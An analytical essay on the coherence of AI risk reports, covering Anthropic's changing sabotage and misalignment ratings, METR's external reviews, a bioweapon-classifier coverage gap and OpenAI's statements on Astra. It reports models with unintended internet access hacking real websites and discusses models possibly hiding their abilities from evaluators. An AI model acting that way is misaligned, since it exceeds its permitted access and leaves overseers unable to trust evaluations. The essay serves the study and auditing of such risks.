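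thezvi cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. This doesn't refute Claim 1, because noticing a badly configured test differs from noticing a misaligned model. But it suggests a lower probability that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model than the company might have assigned beforehand.

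In the report, Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviews the risk assessment. According to thezvi, Claude shares one of his worries, which is that a company may end up training for a measurement it knows it will make. That criticism is useful whoever makes it, but trusting a favourable verdict from Claude on whether Claude models hide their abilities would require assuming that they don't.

### Four ratings in ten months

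Anthropic's rating of this kind of risk has changed since its first report.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

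Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an exercise to prepare for later obligations. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 and the company-wide report of February gave the second. In April, Anthropic added a comparison to the label, saying that the risk had risen but not by how much. The risk might have increased by 10% or tenfold and still been "very low".

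The ratings don't all cover the same threat. In February, the threat was sabotage, which included inadvertent damage, such as innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August it was misalignment, and according to thezvi, Anthropic explicitly excluded honest mistakes. The rating therefore rose even though its scope narrowed in this respect. Under the February scope, the risk from the August models would have been the same or higher.

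Changing a rating isn't incoherent. A coherent assessor who learns something relevant has to change it. But, as when assessors investigate a defeater, today's figure must equal the weighted average of the possible later ones. Suppose an assessor puts the annual risk from a particular model at 0.05% and sees a 20% chance that incidents will come to light that would raise the estimate to 0.2%. The absence of incidents must then lower it to 0.0125%, because

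0.2 × 0.2% + 0.8 × 0.0125% = 0.05%.

Raising the estimate from 0.05% to 0.2% if the incidents happen is coherent. But if the assessor planned to stay at 0.05% when nothing happened, the expected later estimate would be 0.2 × 0.2% + 0.8 × 0.05% = 0.08%, so the current estimate should already be 0.08%. An assessor who expects their estimate to rise on average has left something they already believe out of the current one.

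This rule applies only to a fixed claim. Anthropic could coherently expect its ratings to rise if it expected to build more dangerous models. METR could likewise forecast in its own risk report that rogue deployments would become more robust. Each of Anthropic's ratings covers a different set of models, so the sequence can't show whether the company was slow to revise its opinion. If the August report included a current rating for Opus 4.6, readers could separate the effect of new evidence from that of new models.

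Anthropic attributes the August change to evidence. In the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that the move to "low" reflects greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In August, it maintained that its arguments would "likely still support" a rating of "very low". These two positions fit together if "very low" is the risk when the arguments are sound and "low" is the risk when the possibility of error is included. Suppose the risk is 0.005% if the arguments are sound, and the incidents persuade Anthropic that there is a 5% chance they are not, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then

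0.95 × 0.005% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.055%,

which is "low" on the strict reading. With 0.5% and 20% in place of 0.005% and 1%, it is about 1.5%, which is "low" on the loose one. Both calculations start from "very low". If this is what Anthropic meant, "an abundance of caution" undersells the change, since uncertainty of this kind raises the best estimate as well as the cautious one.

The rule about expected evidence also applies to readers. thezvi had assumed that Anthropic would present the strongest arguments it could find, and he expected better ones than it gave. Reading them left him modestly less confident that the risk was low, although he agreed with several of the claims.

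### A February rating that Anthropic took back

In the August section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic did revise one earlier rating, changing the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap discovered in Anthropic's defences. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block help with such weapons, but the classifiers did not run on the contractors' conversations until April 2026.

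Anthropic's February report listed real-time classifiers among the protections behind its rating. Whether those classifiers covered all the relevant traffic is a leaf claim that can be settled. The February rating may have been coherent given what the assessors knew, but it rested on a false belief about that coverage. Comparing the February labels with one another could not have revealed the error. If Anthropic had published a probability that its safeguards were running everywhere they should be, this case would now count towards its calibration record.

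The Next Web considers the classifier gap the most serious issue in the report, but most coverage led with misalignment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) was typical in emphasizing the change from "very low" to "low".

### What METR's agreement adds

METR has reviewed several of these assessments and repeatedly accepted the risk rating while criticising the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and agreed with the level of risk, but thought some of the supporting claims were weak. Anthropic had estimated the strength of the mitigating factors for each pathway and added four general claims. The first, as METR quotes it, was that any model trained under the company's standard practices was "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals.

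A reviewer can coherently accept a conclusion while rejecting part of the argument for it, since the conclusion may have other support or the weak claims may matter little. METR's agreement with a conclusion therefore doesn't show that it found the argument sound. The agreement is also weaker evidence for the conclusion if METR saw mostly the same evidence as Anthropic. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a rating is right, and that METR, because it relies on much the same evidence, would agree with a right rating 95% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. METR's agreement would then raise the reader's confidence only to about 93%.

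The gap between rating and argument was widest for automated research and development. In February, Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, the risk from it automating any kind of research was very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative. METR found that Anthropic therefore based its judgement of the model's capabilities, and so of the risk, mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR found this support inadequate, but later evidence persuaded it to accept the rating.

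A survey that small leaves a lot of statistical uncertainty. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but it would still measure only what employees believe about the model. Concluding "very low risk" from "can't replace a junior researcher" also requires a separate argument, since a model might greatly accelerate research without replacing anyone.

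By August, Anthropic had added a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. A CoBench score is better evidence than a survey because anyone with the tasks can repeat the measurement. But the 85% threshold is ad hoc. It depends on which problems are in the test, and Anthropic had removed those that Mythos Preview could reliably solve.

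In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risks were low, but thinks it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That threshold is reached when automated research doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI helped. Anthropic believed that the acceleration hadn't quite reached that level.

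METR's two judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of research, not the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic describes it as a possible early warning of much faster progress, perhaps a thousandfold or greater increase in effective scale within a year. Still, the two organisations both called the risk "low" while disagreeing about whether one of the main warning signs had appeared, so a shared label can reveal little about whether assessors agree on the evidence.

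### The terms of the reviews

For the November review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

The terms of review had been weaker a few weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor edits in response to its comments but didn't change their conclusions. That autumn, thezvi summed up METR's position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as questioning the methodology but affirming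 that the risk was low.

A company's veto over a review does the most damage when outsiders don't know the review is under way, because they can't tell that it was blocked. If the company announces every review in advance, outsiders can treat a missing one as a warning. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't.

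METR's handling of revisions is a good model for developers. For both the sabotage report and the February research section, it published a review of the version it first received and another of the revised version, with an appendix on the differences. This lets readers see which weaknesses the company fixed only after a reviewer pointed them out. For the research section, METR recommends that readers use the original review.

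### OpenAI's statements on Astra

OpenAI's documents on Astra give an auditor less to compare. They describe the risk of severe harm as "sufficiently minimised" but don't break it down into parts, so an auditor can't check whether any part exceeds the total. The phrase also combines an estimate of the risk with a decision that the risk is acceptable. Two people could agree on the estimate but disagree about the decision, and a reader couldn't tell from the phrase which one was in dispute.

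The audit over time works better for Astra than for Anthropic's ratings. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to believing that the model was Critical, and both judgments were about the same model and the same definition, so the rule against foreseeable drift applies directly. Suppose OpenAI had at first put the probability that the model was Critical at 30%, with a 30% chance that further tests would raise it to 95%. To be coherent, OpenAI would have to lower the probability to about 2% if the tests didn't raise it. "Cannot rule out" is consistent with those numbers, but also with OpenAI having been privately nearly certain that the tests would confirm its suspicion, in which case it should already have been nearly certain that the model was Critical.

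OpenAI publishes many measured rates for Astra, and someone with access to the prompts and the model could repeat those tests. But these rates cover individual attacks and refusals, and it takes several more steps of reasoning to reach a judgement about severe harm. Anthropic's report is easier to fault largely because it sets out those steps. An auditor who counted contradictions without allowing for this would favour the developer that explained least.

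### What a report has to disclose

A developer could make the missing information public without revealing its training methods or the details of its safeguards.

| Disclosure | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| For each rating: the quantity, unit of harm, period and models, and whether it covers one company or the whole industry | Whether two uses of "low" are comparable |
| A numerical range for each label, and whether the label is a band or only an upper limit | Whether the parts fit the total, using the linear program for coherence |
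| A rating for every factor, and the rule for combining them | Whether the conclusion follows, and which factor matters most |
| The claims that depend on each major premise, and the risk if that premise is false | Whether the developer has counted the same evidence twice |
| A current rating for the models in the previous report | Whether a change reflects new evidence or new models |
| The findings that would raise or lower the rating, with a probability for each | Whether the developer expects its own rating to drift, and later whether its probabilities were calibrated |
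| Each reviewer's access, any right to veto or redact, and all earlier versions | How much weight a reviewer's agreement deserves |

With these disclosures, "low" might become: "expected harm of 0.1–0.2% of a global catastrophe per year, after mitigation, from Mythos 5 and Model 2 as used in July 2026. We put the chance that the models have strong covert capabilities at 5%, and in that case the figure would be 2%." These numbers are again invented, but anyone can check whether they are consistent. Since 5% of 2% is 0.1%, the case in which the models have strong covert capabilities accounts for at least half of the stated risk, and a developer that gave these figures with a total below 0.1% would contradict itself.
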